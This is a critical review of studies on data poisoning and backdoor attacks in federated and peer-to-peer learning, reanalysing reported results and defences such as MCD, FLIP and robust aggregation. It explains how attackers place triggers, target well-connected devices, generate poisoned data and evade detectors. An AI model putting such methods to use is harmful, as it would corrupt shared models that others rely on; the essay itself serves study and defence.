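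So the 4.3% does describe how the model performs on clean data. Whether the flipped labels caused it is another matter, because accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the attack gets stronger:

| Labels flipped on one client | Accuracy on CIC | Accuracy on UNSW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 80.3% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 85.5% |
| 2% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| 3% | 96.8% | 10.0% |
| 4% | 94.9% | 80.7% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 88.2% |
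| 25% | 92.0% | 71.0% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so it doesn't explain an accuracy of 3%. Accuracy was 96.8% both without an attack and with 3% flipping, and 3.2% with 10% flipping, and these two values add up to 100%. They would arise if 96.8% of the test traffic belonged to one class and the model gave the same answer to everything, the common class in the first two cases and the rare class in the third.

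The losses support this reading. A model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the losses that Nowroozi and colleagues report for label flipping on CIC lie between 0.64 and 0.75. The models had apparently learned very little, so a small change could switch all their predictions from one class to the other. Training also used a learning rate picked at random from a wide range, which could cause such a change without any attack.

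The second attack, feature poisoning, alters the column of the data that is most useful for telling the classes apart. With 1% of values altered on CIC, accuracy on ordinary traffic was 96.4%, only 0.4 points lower than without the attack. The attack success rate was 96.3%, which Nowroozi and colleagues measured on test traffic with the same column altered. Accuracy and success rate rise and fall together at other poisoning levels, which suggests that the "success rate" is again the share of correct answers. If so, a high value means that the attack failed, because the model coped well with altered traffic. Neither result is good evidence that corrupting 1% of one client's data ruins a model.

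### Backdoors that spread from peer to peer

In peer-to-peer learning, poisoned data affects distant devices only through their neighbours. *P4L* (2023), a study of private learning among devices without fixed infrastructure, describes shuffling all the labels on malicious peers as more damaging than relabelling a single class. Two other studies tracked how backdoors spread through networks with different topologies.

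*Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru et al., 2024) simulated networks of 100 and 150 devices that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each device had 250 images, with all the digits equally common. Up to 30% of the devices were malicious. The malicious devices added a nine-pixel mark to a fifth of their images and labelled those images 0, but they followed the learning procedure correctly, so the attack consisted only of data poisoning.

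To save bandwidth, each message in the system contains only one of several parts of the model. When 30% of the devices were attackers, placed at random, the honest devices classified 10% to 20% of marked images as 0 in most settings. This was 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack, but far too low for a reliable backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary digits barely changed. When each message contained the whole model or a quarter of it, the backdoor spread much further in most networks, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell too. Pham and colleagues suggest that splitting the model into many parts dilutes the parameters that respond to the mark.

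The experiments also included devices that were online only 20% of the time. This slowed learning, but the backdoor eventually reached a similar level, except when messages contained the whole model, where the attack was weaker. The attackers were offline as often as everyone else, so an attacker who stays connected while honest users come and go might do better.

In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) found much stronger effects with far fewer attackers. In a network of 60 devices learning handwritten digits, three malicious ones (5%) raised the average attack success rate across all participants to about 99%, while accuracy on ordinary digits still reached 97%. But besides putting the trigger on half of their images, these attackers multiplied their updates by ten, which is model poisoning. The result therefore doesn't show how far the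 backdoor would have spread through corrupted data alone.

A later test in the same paper comes closer to pure data poisoning. Syros and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 30 devices, one of them malicious. The attacker added the trigger to only 0.5% of its images, or about eight, and didn't scale up its updates. The backdoor still succeeded when there was no defence. However, the attacker could choose how long to train, which a pure data poisoner can't do.

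The eight-photograph result is also hard to reconcile with the gossip experiment, where 6% of all training images carried the trigger and the backdoor mostly failed. That experiment used a simple one-layer classifier, whereas Syros and colleagues used a network with six convolutional layers, which has more capacity to learn a separate rule for the trigger. The devices also exchanged their models differently. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference decided the outcome, and other researchers need to repeat the eight-photograph result.

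### Why well-connected devices matter

Suppose each device gives equal weight to its own update and those of its neighbours. A device with four neighbours then gives each update a weight of one fifth. If a hub is connected to 40 such devices, the weights they give its update add up to 8, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary device connected to four of them. The weighted mean of Peng and colleagues avoids this imbalance.

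Across the experiments, the attackers' position matters most in networks with hubs. Pham and colleagues placed 45 attackers among 150 devices, either at random or on the best-connected devices. In a network where a few devices had most of the links, choosing the best-connected devices instead of random ones raised the backdoor's success by an average of 48 points. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 38 points, which would make the attack easy to notice. In a "small-world" network, where most devices have a similar number of links and a few shortcuts join distant parts, the differences were only 1 and 6 points.

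A smaller group of attackers can also do nearly as much harm as a larger one if they are on well-connected devices. In the network with hubs, when devices were often offline, 40 attackers on random devices did only about 5% more harm than 20 on the best-connected devices. Five attackers had almost no effect with either placement.

Syros and colleagues found that the attackers' position in the network affected the speed of the attack more than its final strength. In the 60-device small-world network, attackers on central devices were about twice as successful as randomly placed ones when accuracy had reached 90% to 93%. Once accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor worked almost everywhere regardless of placement. Protecting central devices would therefore help a lot if training stopped early, but very little if it ran to the end.

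An attacker doesn't need to see the whole network to succeed. When Syros and colleagues let the attacker see only a fifth of the devices and choose the best positions among them, the final success rate was 98%, compared with 99% for an attacker who could see the whole network.

### Checking a neighbour's model against local data

A peer has an advantage over a federated server because it holds labelled examples. It can run each incoming model on them and check whether that model makes more mistakes than the peer's own.

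*Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) uses a simpler version of this check. Each device first lowers its trust in neighbours whose models are far from the median of those it receives. This works poorly when attackers cooperate, because their models resemble one another and make the honest ones look unusual. The device also monitors its own model's loss on its own data. If its neighbours' models agree closely and its trust in them is high, but the loss stays high, the device treats this as a sign of collusion and gives its own model a weight of 95% for ten rounds.

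Bouhaddi and Adi tested the method with 50 devices that held uneven collections of handwritten digits and had four neighbours on average. The attackers sent poisoned updates to one target device. Distance from the median, used alone, identified more than 65% of malicious neighbours when there was only one, 42% when they made up two fifths of the neighbourhood, and 18% when every neighbour was malicious. The full method identified over 90% in every case. Bouhaddi and Adi don't give the share of honest neighbours that it flagged by mistake, and a device that flagged every neighbour would also score well when all of them are malicious.

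A device that gives its own model 95% of the weight in each round is only partly protected from its neighbours' models. After ten rounds, those models can make up to $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$ of the mixture, ignoring what the device learns from its own data in the meantime.

A device can also test a model only on the kinds of data it holds. A device with no pictures of dogs can't detect that a model has stopped recognising them, and a good model from a neighbour with very different data may perform poorly on the device's own. Backdoors are even harder to catch this way, because a backdoored model's loss on the device's images stays low.

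Syros and colleagues use clipping, which shortens any update above a maximum length, instead of judging the neighbours' models. Each device's own updates can be ten times as long as those of its neighbours, since its own data is known to be clean. With 10% attackers in the 60-device network, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero and kept accuracy at 96%. The trimmed mean left the success rate at 100%, and applying one strict limit to every update reduced it only to 40% and lowered accuracy much more.

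On CIFAR-10, the devices needed about 50 rounds without clipping before their models were similar enough for learning to speed up. Stricter limits on neighbours' updates also lowered accuracy, because each device learned less from its neighbours. Syros and colleagues left for future work the case of attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

### What changes the results most

The share of devices that attackers control has the clearest effect. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that at most 0.1% of phones in a large network would have poisoned data, but most experiments set the share far higher. Tolpegin and colleagues found no loss in dog recognition at 2%, which is already 20 times that estimate. Shares of 10% or more are more plausible in a federation of ten hospitals, where one dishonest member is enough, or in an open network where anyone can add devices.

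The number of clients in each round determines how much the results fluctuate. If five of 50 clients are malicious and each round draws five at random, about 58% of rounds contain no attacker, but a single attacker makes up a fifth of any round it joins. Tolpegin and colleagues compared final models according to whether the last round included an attacker. The model recognised 73.1% of dogs after a last round without attackers and 57.5% after one with them. For coats in Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 89.6% and 51.5%. When the number of attackers rose by three or four from one round to the next, recall fell by as much as 40 to 60 points, and it rose by similar amounts when the number dropped. The simple model of averaging predicts such swings only when the system learns quickly from each round, as it evidently did here. A single accuracy figure from the end of training can therefore depend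 heavily on which clients were drawn in the last round.

Attackers can get selected for training more often by keeping their devices available. Google's keyboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker could keep malicious phones plugged in all day. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by raising the probability that each selected client was malicious to between 60% and 90%. When attackers made up at least 10% of all clients, recall on the targeted class could fall by more than 20 percentage points.

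Unevenly distributed data can help or hinder an attack. In the digit experiments of Syros and colleagues, it made the backdoor more successful because fewer honest devices had enough correct examples of each class to counter the attackers' enlarged updates. In their CIFAR-10 test without enlarged updates, they needed three attackers with uneven data to roughly match the success of one with evenly distributed data. Attackers are also easier to find when data is evenly distributed. When Tolpegin and colleagues plotted the part of each update that concerned the targeted class, malicious clients formed a separate group even at a 2% share. The honest clients all had similar data, so little else could have produced separate groups.

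The damage does not consistently increase with task difficulty. With 30% attackers, the targeted class lost 49.5 points in CIFAR-10 and 28.7 in the easier Fashion-MNIST, but with 20% attackers the loss was slightly larger in Fashion-MNIST. The number of classes has a more predictable effect. Xiong and colleagues attribute the better resistance of CIFAR-100 to its 100 classes, since swapping two labels corrupts a much smaller part of the task. Having 100 classes also makes the damage harder to see, because each class accounts for only one point of overall accuracy.

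## Experiments in which attackers generate the poisoned data

In the experiments described so far, attackers corrupted examples that their devices already held. Some attackers have reasons to generate new examples instead. Their device may hold only a few pictures of the class they want to target, or they may be able to add files to it but not change the stored ones. The device may also be simulated, with no user's pictures to corrupt. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that a laptop can simulate many fake phones with Android emulators.

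Another reason to generate poisoned data is to avoid detection. A server can often spot label flipping by comparing updates, so several teams have tried to generate examples that do the same harm but are harder to spot.

### Generated examples with false labels

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes PoisonGAN, a 2020 attack in which the attacker uses the shared model as the GAN's second network, the one that judges whether an example looks real. The shared model has learned from every client's data, so its feedback can steer the generator towards features that the attacker's own examples lack. The attacker then gives the generated pictures false labels and trains on them. The shared model does poorly at recognising realistic examples when it has barely trained, so the attacker may have to wait many rounds before starting.

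Generated pictures seem to add very little to a label-flipping attack. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, compared label flipping alone with label flipping after PoisonGAN had enlarged each malicious client's dataset by a tenth. With 30% malicious clients and evenly distributed data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.9% without the generated pictures and 72.7% with them. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 46.7% and 46.9%. More generated pictures might have had a larger effect.

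A 2023 experiment with photographs of grapevine leaves avoided the wait by training a GAN from scratch. The federation's model classified leaves as healthy or as having one of three diseases, and one attacker controlled 30% of the clients. The attacker pooled these clients' photographs, enlarged the small collection by flipping, rotating and zooming the images, and trained the GAN on the result. The attacker then added the generated images to the stored photographs, which were left unchanged.

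In the targeted version, the GAN produced leaves with leaf blight, which the attacker labelled healthy. The shared model then called 58% of blighted leaves healthy, compared with 2.5% without an attack. Three robust aggregation rules, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, each lowered this only to about 51%. In the untargeted version, the GAN produced leaves of all four classes, and the attacker labelled them at random. Accuracy fell by 25 to 30 points, and the robust rules recovered only 5 to 7 of them. Later training on clean images restored the model's accuracy. The malicious clients also kept training on their genuine photographs, which probably kept their updates close enough to the honest ones to get past the robust rules.

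The generated leaves weren't especially realistic. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images on which 0 is a perfect match, fell from about 500 to about 160 during the GAN's training. The experiment also compared the poisoned model only with an unpoisoned one. It had no run in which the attacker simply relabelled real leaves, so we can't tell how much of the damage required a GAN.

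Liu and colleagues made that comparison with their own attack, PoiCGAN, which trains a generator to produce mislabelled images. A conditional GAN consists of a generator, which makes images to match a given label, and a second network, which learns to reject images that don't match their labels. In PoiCGAN, the second network trains on real images in which one class carries the label of another, such as scratched steel labelled as patchy steel. It learns to accept the mismatch, so the generator learns to produce scratches when given the label for patches.

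The PoiCGAN experiments used industrial photographs of power-line faults, steel defects and surface textures, with 20 clients, 40% of them malicious. On average, the model gave the attacker's label to 84% of the images in the targeted class, and its overall accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points. Three older attacks, one of them plain label flipping, had success rates 15.6 to 30.8 points lower and reduced accuracy by more than 20 points on average. The paper's abstract describes PoiCGAN's success rate as "83.97% higher" than the older attacks', but in the results 83.97% is the success rate itself.

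The gap widened when the server used a defence such as RLR, which adjusts the learning rate according to the direction and size of the clients' updates, or FLAME, which clusters the updates and adds random noise.

| Defence | Images | Success of label flipping | Success of PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Textures | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| RLR | Steel defects | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| FLAME | Power lines | 8.7% | 56.5% |

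These results are good evidence that generated examples can get past defences that stop ordinary label flipping, but the success rates appear to come from very few test images. The power-line rates correspond to 2 and 13 out of 23 images, and the others are all multiples of 5%, as they would be for a class of 20. With 13 successes in 23, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 74%. Chance is still unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the table, but it could easily explain PoiCGAN's lead over the best older attack on steel defects (70% to 55%).

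Liu and colleagues also tested each defence on only one set of images, so the effect of the defence can't be separated from that of the dataset. PoiCGAN wasn't particularly stealthy on steel defects either, as accuracy fell to 77.3%, compared with 88.0% under label flipping and 94.4% with neither an attack nor a defence.

PoiCGAN's success rate rose at first and then fell as Liu and colleagues trained the generator for longer and its images became more realistic. They explain that nearly perfect images turn the attack back into ordinary label flipping, which conflicts more strongly with what the model learns from the honest clients' data.

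### Blurred examples with correct labels

Two other attacks leave the labels correct, so all the harm has to come from the images. Flawless pictures of dogs labelled "dog" would help the model, so both attacks limit the quality of what the generator produces. The images keep the broad features of their class but contain noise that misleads training.

VagueGAN, the version by Sun and colleagues, weakens the GAN's second network and stops training before the images become sharp. Each malicious client then replaces every real example with a generated one that has the same label.

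They also offer a proof that the handicap changes what the generator learns, but its conclusion can't be right. If $p_d$ is the distribution of real images and $p_g$ that of generated ones, the proof ends with

$$p_g(x)=c\,p_d(x),\qquad c<1$$

for every image $x$. Probabilities must add up to one on both sides, which is impossible if one side is always smaller. The handicap multiplies the second network's output by a constant, and the network can cancel this by shrinking its output. In theory, then, the best generator is still one that copies the real data exactly. If VagueGAN's images are vague in practice, the likelier reason is that training stops early or that the generator has too little data.

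The diffusion attack in *PCDM* makes two changes to an ordinary diffusion model. It adds a random vector at each denoising step, which shifts the images away from real ones. It also uses fewer and coarser steps, so some noise remains. As with VagueGAN, the labels are copies of the real ones and the generated images replace the client's data.

The coarser steps save time as well. Training the model and producing 3,000 images took about three to three and a half minutes, compared with 19 to 24 minutes for a standard diffusion model. VagueGAN was slightly faster. *PCDM* describes the attack as suitable for small wireless devices, but these times come from a data-centre graphics processor. The attacker may not need a fast device, though, because the data has to be ready only once, before training, and could be generated elsewhere and copied over.

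### How much generation adds

*PCDM* compares the two generators with simpler attacks on the same tasks. The table shows accuracy when the data is evenly distributed and 30% of the clients are malicious.

| Attack | What the malicious clients train on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real data | 76.3% | 55.7% |
| Label flipping | Real images, some with false labels | 72.9% | 46.7% |
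| Heavy noise | Real images with random noise added | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| VagueGAN | Generated images | 71.9% | 39.4% |
| PCDM | Generated images | 71.7% | 37.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion attack lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points more than label flipping does. On CIFAR-100, it lowers accuracy by 18.4 points, about twice the 9.0-point drop from label flipping. The CIFAR-100 gap is narrower when the data is uneven, with accuracy falling from 53.4% to 41.4% under label flipping and to 37.2% under the diffusion attack.

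However, the comparison with label flipping favours the generators because they corrupt more data. Sun and colleagues' label-flipping attack relabels one class, or apparently ten on CIFAR-100, which is a tenth of the classes in each case. Malicious clients with 30% of the data therefore corrupt about 3% of all examples when they flip labels, whereas the generators replace the full 30%. Relabelling so few classes also can't lower overall accuracy by much more than ten percentage points. Attackers who flipped every label they held might do as much damage as the generators, or more.

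Heavy noise is a fairer comparison because it also spoils every image. On CIFAR-10, the generators lower accuracy by little more than a point more than heavy noise does. On CIFAR-100, the difference is 9 points for VagueGAN and 11 for the diffusion attack. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on Mini-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy there fell from 49.3% to 36.2% with heavy noise and to 29.4% with VagueGAN. Generated images therefore seem to do more harm than noisy ones on difficult tasks.

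Some of this harm may come from a lack of data rather than from the attack's design. If 100 clients share CIFAR-100 equally, each has only five images per class to train a generator on. *PCDM* attributes the damage an unmodified diffusion model does on CIFAR-100 to the shortage of data on each client. An honest client that trained a generator on so few images could unintentionally harm the shared model in much the same way.

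The malicious clients also withhold their real images. If they had simply dropped out, the model would have had 30% fewer examples to learn from and would probably have been less accurate. A run without those clients would show how much accuracy the model loses from the missing data, and only the rest of the loss would be due to the generated images.

The smallest share of attackers in the comparison is 5%, far above what is plausible in a large network of phones. At that share, the diffusion attack lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.2 points and label flipping by 0.6. An operator would have trouble telling either loss from ordinary variation between training runs.

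### Is diffusion more damaging than a GAN?

*PCDM* claims that its diffusion attack is consistently more effective than the others, particularly on complex tasks such as CIFAR-100, but its results are less clear. Across 32 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attacker share, the diffusion attack does more damage than VagueGAN in 25, less in five and the same in two. On CIFAR-100, each attack does more damage in four of the eight combinations. With evenly distributed data and 20% malicious clients, for example, VagueGAN lowers accuracy to 42.4% and the diffusion attack to 44.7%.

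The source of the figures is also a problem. The 192 accuracy figures that *PCDM* gives for the six older attacks, and its figures without an attack, are the same after rounding as those of Sun and colleagues, yet the two papers describe different setups. *PCDM* describes a federation of 100 clients, 20 of which train in each round, while Sun and colleagues describe 60 clients, with 10 drawn in each round. *PCDM* also states that all attacks used the same random seeds and the same division of the data.

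Training involves so much randomness that two different federations would not produce identical results, so either the older figures were carried over and only the diffusion attack ran in the new federation, or one of the papers describes its set-up incorrectly. If the figures were carried over, the number of clients could partly explain the differences between the two generators. Most of these differences are smaller than one percentage point anyway, so there is little reason to believe that one attack is more damaging than the other.

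### Uniform images leave a trace

VagueGAN makes malicious clients harder to find by ordinary means. Many defences condense each client's parameters into two numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps as much of the variation between models as possible. In a plot of these numbers, clients that flip labels form a group far from the honest ones, even if PoisonGAN has added to their data. Clients that use VagueGAN appear in the middle of the honest group. VagueGAN also causes smaller swings in accuracy from round to round than the other attacks, so the accuracy curve looks less suspicious.

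But the models that a VagueGAN client sends in different rounds are unusually alike. Sun and colleagues built a defence on this observation, called MCD (model consistency-based defence). The server stores the two numbers for every model a client sends over a period of 80 rounds. If $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the resulting points for one client, it calculates their centre and their average distance from it:

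$$\bar z=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m z_t,\qquad d=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m\lVert z_t-\bar z\rVert$$

Sun and colleagues call $d$ the client's footprint. The server compares each client's centre and footprint with those of a client it knows to be honest and of other clients similar to that one. A client's suspicion score rises the farther its centre is from theirs and, judging by the reported scores, the smaller its footprint is than theirs. The server removes clients whose score exceeds the median by a chosen factor between 1 and 3.

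In a test with 20 clients, the four that used VagueGAN had footprints of 0.9 to 1.4, and the other 16 had footprints of 3.3 to 8.3. The suspicion scores were at least 7.9 for the four and at most 3.5 for the rest. With a factor of nearly 3, the server would have removed all four attackers and no honest clients, but with a factor of 2, it would also have removed one honest client.

MCD has several limitations:

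- The server needs at least one client that is certainly honest. It can play this part itself, but then it needs suitable training data.
- Sun and colleagues state that the method works when the attacker keeps using the same GAN model. Someone who varied it might escape.
- The first check comes after 80 rounds, and by then the attackers may have taken part many times.
- Each client has to take part often enough for its footprint to mean something. With 10 of 60 clients drawn per round, a client trains about 13 times in 80 rounds. In a network of millions of phones, most would train once or not at all.

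*PCDM* attributes the small footprint to mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image because those are enough to fool its second network. Diffusion models are less prone to this. In *PCDM*'s plots, the diffusion attack's updates are spread about as widely as honest ones, and MCD does not detect them effectively. *PCDM* also tested the other seven detection methods on Fashion-MNIST, and they did poorly too.

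*PCDM* rates each detection method with a score from 0 to 100:

$$100\times\big(0.6\times\text{detection rate}+0.4\times(1-\text{false-alarm rate})\big)$$

A method that flags every client scores 60 and one that flags nobody scores 40, so a method can get a middling score without distinguishing malicious clients from honest ones.

The six people who wrote the paper on VagueGAN and MCD also wrote *PCDM*, with one more colleague. They have now proposed an attack, a defence that catches it, and a second attack that evades the defence. They know MCD well enough to find its weaknesses, but they had no particular reason to adapt it to diffusion models. If an independent team tried to make MCD work against the new attack, the results would be much better evidence of whether diffusion removes the trace.

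### Generated images and robust aggregation

*PCDM* also tests the diffusion attack against three robust rules, with a larger neural network than in its comparison with the other attacks. Multi-Krum is a variant of Krum that uses several of the best-scoring updates instead of one. SignGuard filters updates by their direction and length, and LASA does so separately for each layer of the network.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
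|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 90.3% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| SignGuard | 89.9% | 85.3% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| LASA | 92.0% | 85.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

The attack is a substantial threat to only some of these defences, although *PCDM* concludes that it is a substantial threat to all of them. With Multi-Krum, the attack lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. Multi-Krum's main weakness, like Krum's, is its low accuracy when there is no attack. LASA reduces the accuracy lost to the attack on CIFAR-100 from 10.7 points to 2.8, and lowers accuracy by only 2 points when there is no attack.

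On CIFAR-10 the attack does succeed, with the best robust rule ending up only about one point above the plain mean. But on CIFAR-100 a rule that filters updates reduced the damage by almost three quarters, which should have been difficult if the attack's updates were statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. *PCDM* claims that they are, and takes the attack's success against so many defences as proof.

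The larger network also made the attack less harmful. Under plain averaging with 30% malicious clients, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by 10.7 points with the larger network and 18.4 with the smaller one. The damage done by generated data therefore depends on the model as well as the attack.

### Attackers who need no data

An attacker who can rewrite model updates has little need for a data generator. For example, Xie and colleagues' PoisonedFL attack uses fake clients that have no training data and no information about the honest clients beyond the shared model.

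Xie and colleagues began by observing that older model-poisoning attacks partly cancel themselves out. They trained a digit recogniser with one fake client for every five genuine ones, and the server used the trimmed mean. They recorded whether the attackers pushed each parameter up or down, and how often that direction changed between rounds. In one older attack, the direction changed for more than 35% of the parameters each round. In another, the rate was only about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, during which the model made many errors. The rate later rose above 40%, and the model became accurate again even though the attack continued.

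PoisonedFL avoids this by choosing a random direction at the start and pushing the model that way in every round. It adjusts the strength of the push according to whether earlier updates seem to have had any effect. Xie and colleagues report that it overcame eight defences on five datasets and in many cases left the model no better than random guessing. In most cases it also caused more errors than older attacks, even when those attacks had access to all genuine clients' models.

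None of the generated-data attacks comes close to this. With 30% malicious clients and no defence, a CIFAR-10 model under the diffusion attack still classified 71.7% of images correctly. An attacker who controls the training software therefore has little reason to generate data, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argued. Generated data matters mainly where an attacker can put files on a device but can't change the program that trains on them.

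PoisonedFL also makes it harder to catch attackers by their consistency. An earlier defence, FLDetector, looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, and PoisonedFL evades it by always pushing in the same direction. MCD instead looks for clients that vary too little. Xie and colleagues designed their own check for updates that never change direction, but found that the attack could evade it by reversing a small random part of the push in each round, with little loss of effectiveness.

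## Experiments in which honest clients train on synthetic data

Honest clients can generate synthetic data too, either to reduce the attackers' share of the training data or to fill in missing classes. Researchers need to run the same attack with and without the synthetic data to find out whether it protects the model.

### A speech recogniser with synthetic voices

*Federated Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition* (Mai, 2024), a master's thesis from Arcada University of Applied Sciences in Finland, is the most direct test of whether synthetic data helps or hurts. Mai simulated 40 clients that trained for 20 rounds to recognise spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". The real data was a public collection of about 100,000 one-second recordings. Mai added 70,695 clips of the same 35 words, generated with Amazon's speech synthesiser, Polly. Generating them took five minutes and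 cost less than $2.

With no attack, the synthetic clips raised the final accuracy by two percentage points, from 0.85 to 0.87, and lowered the loss by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.52. In the conclusion, Mai incorrectly describes the accuracy gain as a ten percent improvement, a figure that may come from the fall in loss.

Even the two-point gain may not be due to the synthetic speech. Each client had about 71% more clips to train on in every round, so it probably updated its model more often. Over only 20 rounds, the extra training alone could have raised accuracy. A run in which clients repeated some of their real clips instead would have tested this. Mai also reports no repeated runs and doesn't specify whether the test recordings included synthetic voices, which may be easier to recognise.

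The synthetic clips probably had very little variety. Mai's script requested each word about 2,000 times, each time in a voice chosen at random from Polly's small set of standard US English voices, and varied nothing else. If Polly always returns the same audio for the same word and voice, eight voices would give only 280 different recordings among the 70,695 clips.

### What the speech attacks can show

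Mai's label-flipping attack relabelled recordings with a different word chosen at random. The other attacks changed the sound. Pitch boosting raised the pitch slightly and added a short high-pitched signal at the loudest point. Mai also stretched recordings, shifted them in time, and added white or pink noise. Only label flipping and pitch boosting were used on both datasets.

| Attack | Accuracy with real clips only | Accuracy with real and synthetic clips |
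|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 80% of a client's labels | Fell from 0.81 to below 0.71 in one round | No separate figure |
| Label flipping, 100% of a client's labels | Fell from 0.79 to below 0.23 in one round | No separate figure |
| Label flipping, various percentages | – | Fell from about 0.80 to 0.70 |
| Pitch boosting | Slightly lower than without an attack | At most 2% lower |
| Stretching | Not tested | Fell from about 0.80 to 0.70, ended at 0.85 |
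| Shifting | Not tested | Fell from about 0.70 to 0.65, ended at 0.86 |
| White or pink noise | Not tested | Ended about 5% lower |

The table doesn't show whether synthetic data reduced the damage from label flipping, because no run with synthetic data is known to have faced an attack as strong as one without it. On real data alone, label flipping caused falls of 56 points and, with 80% of the labels flipped, about 10 points. On the combined data it caused a 10-point fall, but Mai doesn't say what percentage of the labels was flipped.

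Chance also decided when the attacks took effect. With 90% of labels flipped, accuracy on the real data stayed fairly stable over the last ten rounds, which Mai attributes to the server not selecting the affected clients. If the server draws $m$ of 40 clients per round, the probability that it misses one particular client ten times in a row is

$$\left(1-\frac{m}{40}\right)^{10}$$

This is 35% if the server draws four clients and 6% if it draws ten. So the server probably drew only a few clients per round, which would also explain how one client could do so much damage. Mai doesn't give the number drawn or the number of malicious clients. Unless the runs use the same client selections or are repeated, a difference between two accuracy curves may come only from differences in when the attackers were drawn.

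Two other studies show how much such details matter. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) compared attacks with the same overall share of flipped labels. Some types of model withstood the attack better when a few clients flipped many labels each, and others when many clients flipped a few each. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, re-tested an attack that divides its trigger among several clients. The attack's inventors had assumed that all the attackers would train in the same rounds. When clients were instead drawn at random, the divided trigger's average success rate on CIFAR-10 late in the attack was 38%, compared with 58% for a single fixed trigger of the same size.

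There is also no reason to expect dilution in Mai's experiment. Every client, including the malicious ones, received more data, so the attackers' share of the total weight stayed the same.

The title of the thesis refers to backdoors, but Mai measured only overall accuracy and loss. Pitch boosting was originally a backdoor attack, but a fall of up to 2% in accuracy can't show whether the model learned to respond to the high-pitched signal. Mai's procedure for the attack changes only the sound and specifies no target label, so there may have been no backdoor to learn.

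Mai concludes that the model recovered well from attacks, particularly when few clients trained in each round, but could recover from label flipping only if the malicious client was excluded from later rounds. Mai also concludes that synthetic data greatly improved the model's resilience. The results support at most a small gain in accuracy when there is no attack.

Alsereidi, Awadallah and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, similarly used synthetic data from a GAN to enlarge a dataset that was too small. They trained models to detect malicious intentions from recordings of brain activity. The best classifier on the original dataset reached 95% accuracy, and a different classifier did best on the GAN-generated dataset, with 93.5%. The researchers also flipped labels on varying numbers of clients and found that compromising one client did the least damage. But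 the two accuracy figures come from different classifiers on different datasets, so they don't show whether the generated data reduced the damage from flipped labels.

### Generated triggers with correct labels

Training on more recordings of ordinary speech can't teach a model to ignore a trigger, because the recordings don't contain the trigger. Honest clients can instead search for patterns that fool the current model, add them to their own images and train on the altered images with the correct labels. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a defence.

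An honest client begins with an image $x$ from one class and looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign it to another class, $y_t$. It changes the image to

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ contains the colours of the pattern, and the mask $m$ determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The client adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(M(x'),y_t\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1$$

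The first term is small when the model $M$ gives the altered image the label $y_t$. The second is small when the pattern covers little of the image, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. If the model contains a backdoor, this search may find something close to the attacker's trigger, since a small trigger is designed to change the model's label easily.

For example, the client then adds the pattern to pictures of dogs, labels them "dog" and trains on them alongside the unaltered pictures. It needs no information about the real trigger and sends the server only its usual update. If it has more than five pictures of both classes, it can train against patterns that turn dogs into cats and patterns that turn cats into dogs, but with pictures of only one class it can train against only one of these kinds.

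Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When attackers took part continuously, their success rate remained 100% in most cases under the other defences tested, but fell to around 15% under FLIP. The finished model also rejects inputs it has low confidence in classifying, so the 15% reflects that filter as well as the generated data. FLIP also remained effective against an attack they designed to take the defence into account.

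A proof for a model with one layer of parameters shows that if the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one, training on it raises the model's loss on backdoored images and only slightly changes its loss on clean images. A client can't check whether the recovered trigger is close enough without knowing the real one.

FLIP's lead over other defences may be smaller when attackers take part less often. Dao and colleagues let an attacker control 10% of clients and picked the participating clients at random. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a fixed trigger succeeded 5% of the time against Krum, 49% against a limit on the length of updates and 83% against the trimmed mean. Krum can therefore keep the success rate well below the 100% typical in the FLIP experiments, although it often loses accuracy on clean data.

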